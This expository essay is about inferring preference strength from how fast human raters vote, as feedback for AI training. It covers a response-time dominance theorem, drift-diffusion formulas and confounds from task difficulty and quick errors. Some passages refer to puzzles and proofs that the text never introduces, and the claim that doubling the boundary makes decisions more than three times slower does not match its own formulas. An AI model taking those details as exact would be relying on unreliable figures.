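Response times can help developers learn more from the votes they already collect. People often decide quickly when one option seems much better and slowly when the options seem close. In the published version of *Time Will Tell* (2021), Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer prove that response times can reveal a preference even when the noise is lopsided. If option A has at least as many votes as option B within every possible response-time limit, then A is worth at least as much as B on average.

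The proof is short. Let v be how much better A seems than B on a particular occasion. Votes for A before a deadline are the occasions when A seemed better by at least some amount z, and an earlier deadline corresponds to a larger z. The condition therefore means that, for every z, A seems better by z at least as often as B does. Since

$$\mathbb{E}[v] = \int_0^\infty \big[P(v \ge z) - P(v \le -z)\big]\,dz$$

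the average of v can't be negative. If the errors average zero, this average is the true value gap.

The result changes what a learner would conclude about the shopper who valued apricot jam at 1 more than peach. On six visits out of ten, peach seemed better by only 1, so she chose it slowly. On the other four, apricot seemed better by 4, so she chose it quickly. Apricot leads when only the fast choices are counted, but peach leads when the slow ones are included. Because neither jam leads at every deadline, the learner draws no conclusion, whereas the votes alone would have suggested that she preferred peach.

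Recent methods get more from response times by assuming a particular model of how people decide. In the drift-diffusion model, evidence builds up noisily at an average rate equal to the value gap until it reaches a boundary at a for one option or −a for the other. The chance of choosing the better option and the average decision time are then

$$P = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-2a \times \text{gap})}, \qquad T = \frac{a}{\text{gap}}\tanh(a \times \text{gap})$$

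*Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) points out that the first formula is the Bradley–Terry model. If a vote for the better option counts as 1 and a vote for the other as −1, dividing the average vote by the average time gives exactly gap/a. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) sets a = 1/2 and uses this relationship to adapt a model to people whose preferences differ from those it was trained on.

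Response times help most when preferences are strong, according to *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024). With *a* = 1/2, people choose the better option 99.3% of the time when the gap between the options is 5, and 99.8% when it is 6. It would take thousands of votes to tell these rates apart. But the average decision is 16% faster with the larger gap, which is much easier to detect.

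All this assumes that people answer slowly when they value the options about equally. *Integrating Response Time and Attention Duration in Bayesian Preference Learning* (2025) makes the same assumption. *ResponseRank* (2025) supports it with experiments in which people judged how strongly others wanted something by how fast those others decided. But a hard task can also slow people down. On the route and bulb puzzles, people took longer over the hard versions although every right answer paid the same. In *PhyGround* (2026), people who scored AI-generated videos for physical realism spent longest on the videos raters disagreed about most. They were not choosing between two similar videos, though some may have hesitated between neighbouring scores.

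Suppose, in the drift-diffusion model, that difficulty means raters take in only a fraction c of the gap between two answers, so evidence builds up at a rate of c × gap. Both formulas then depend on c and the gap only through their product. For the two proofs, a gap of 5 and a c of 0.016 give a rate of 0.08. Two proofs that differ by 0.08, and that anyone can judge, would produce the same votes and response times. In this case, the developer can't use response times to tell difficulty from a small gap, however many they record.

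Difficulty can also make people more careful, which moves the boundaries apart. Suppose the gap is 1, and raters double a from 1/2 to 1 because a question looks tricky. They are now right 88% of the time instead of 73%, but take more than three times as long. A method that keeps a at 1/2 will infer a gap of 2 from the votes alone and 0.5 from the votes and times together. The disagreement between these estimates is at least a sign that the assumed a is wrong, and a method could correct for this by estimating a separately for each kind of question. *Preference Learning with Response Time* notes that a depends on both the task and the person, and that recorded times include the time people need to take in the question. For AI answers, this includes the time spent reading them, so long answers could make every preference look weak.

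Raters make some errors quickly. A rater who misses the division by zero and likes the layout may choose the flawed proof at once. If most raters do this, more of them will have chosen the flawed proof than the other one by any deadline, and Alós-Ferrer and colleagues' test will wrongly indicate that raters prefer it. This doesn't contradict their theorem, which assumes that errors average zero, because these errors all favour the same proof.

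A developer could find out more by pointing out the suspicious line to some raters without saying whether it is wrong. If the valid proof's share of the vote rises from 52% to 95%, the first raters had trouble finding the flaw. If it stays at 52%, the raters who were shown the line either don't care about the flaw or still can't tell that it is one.
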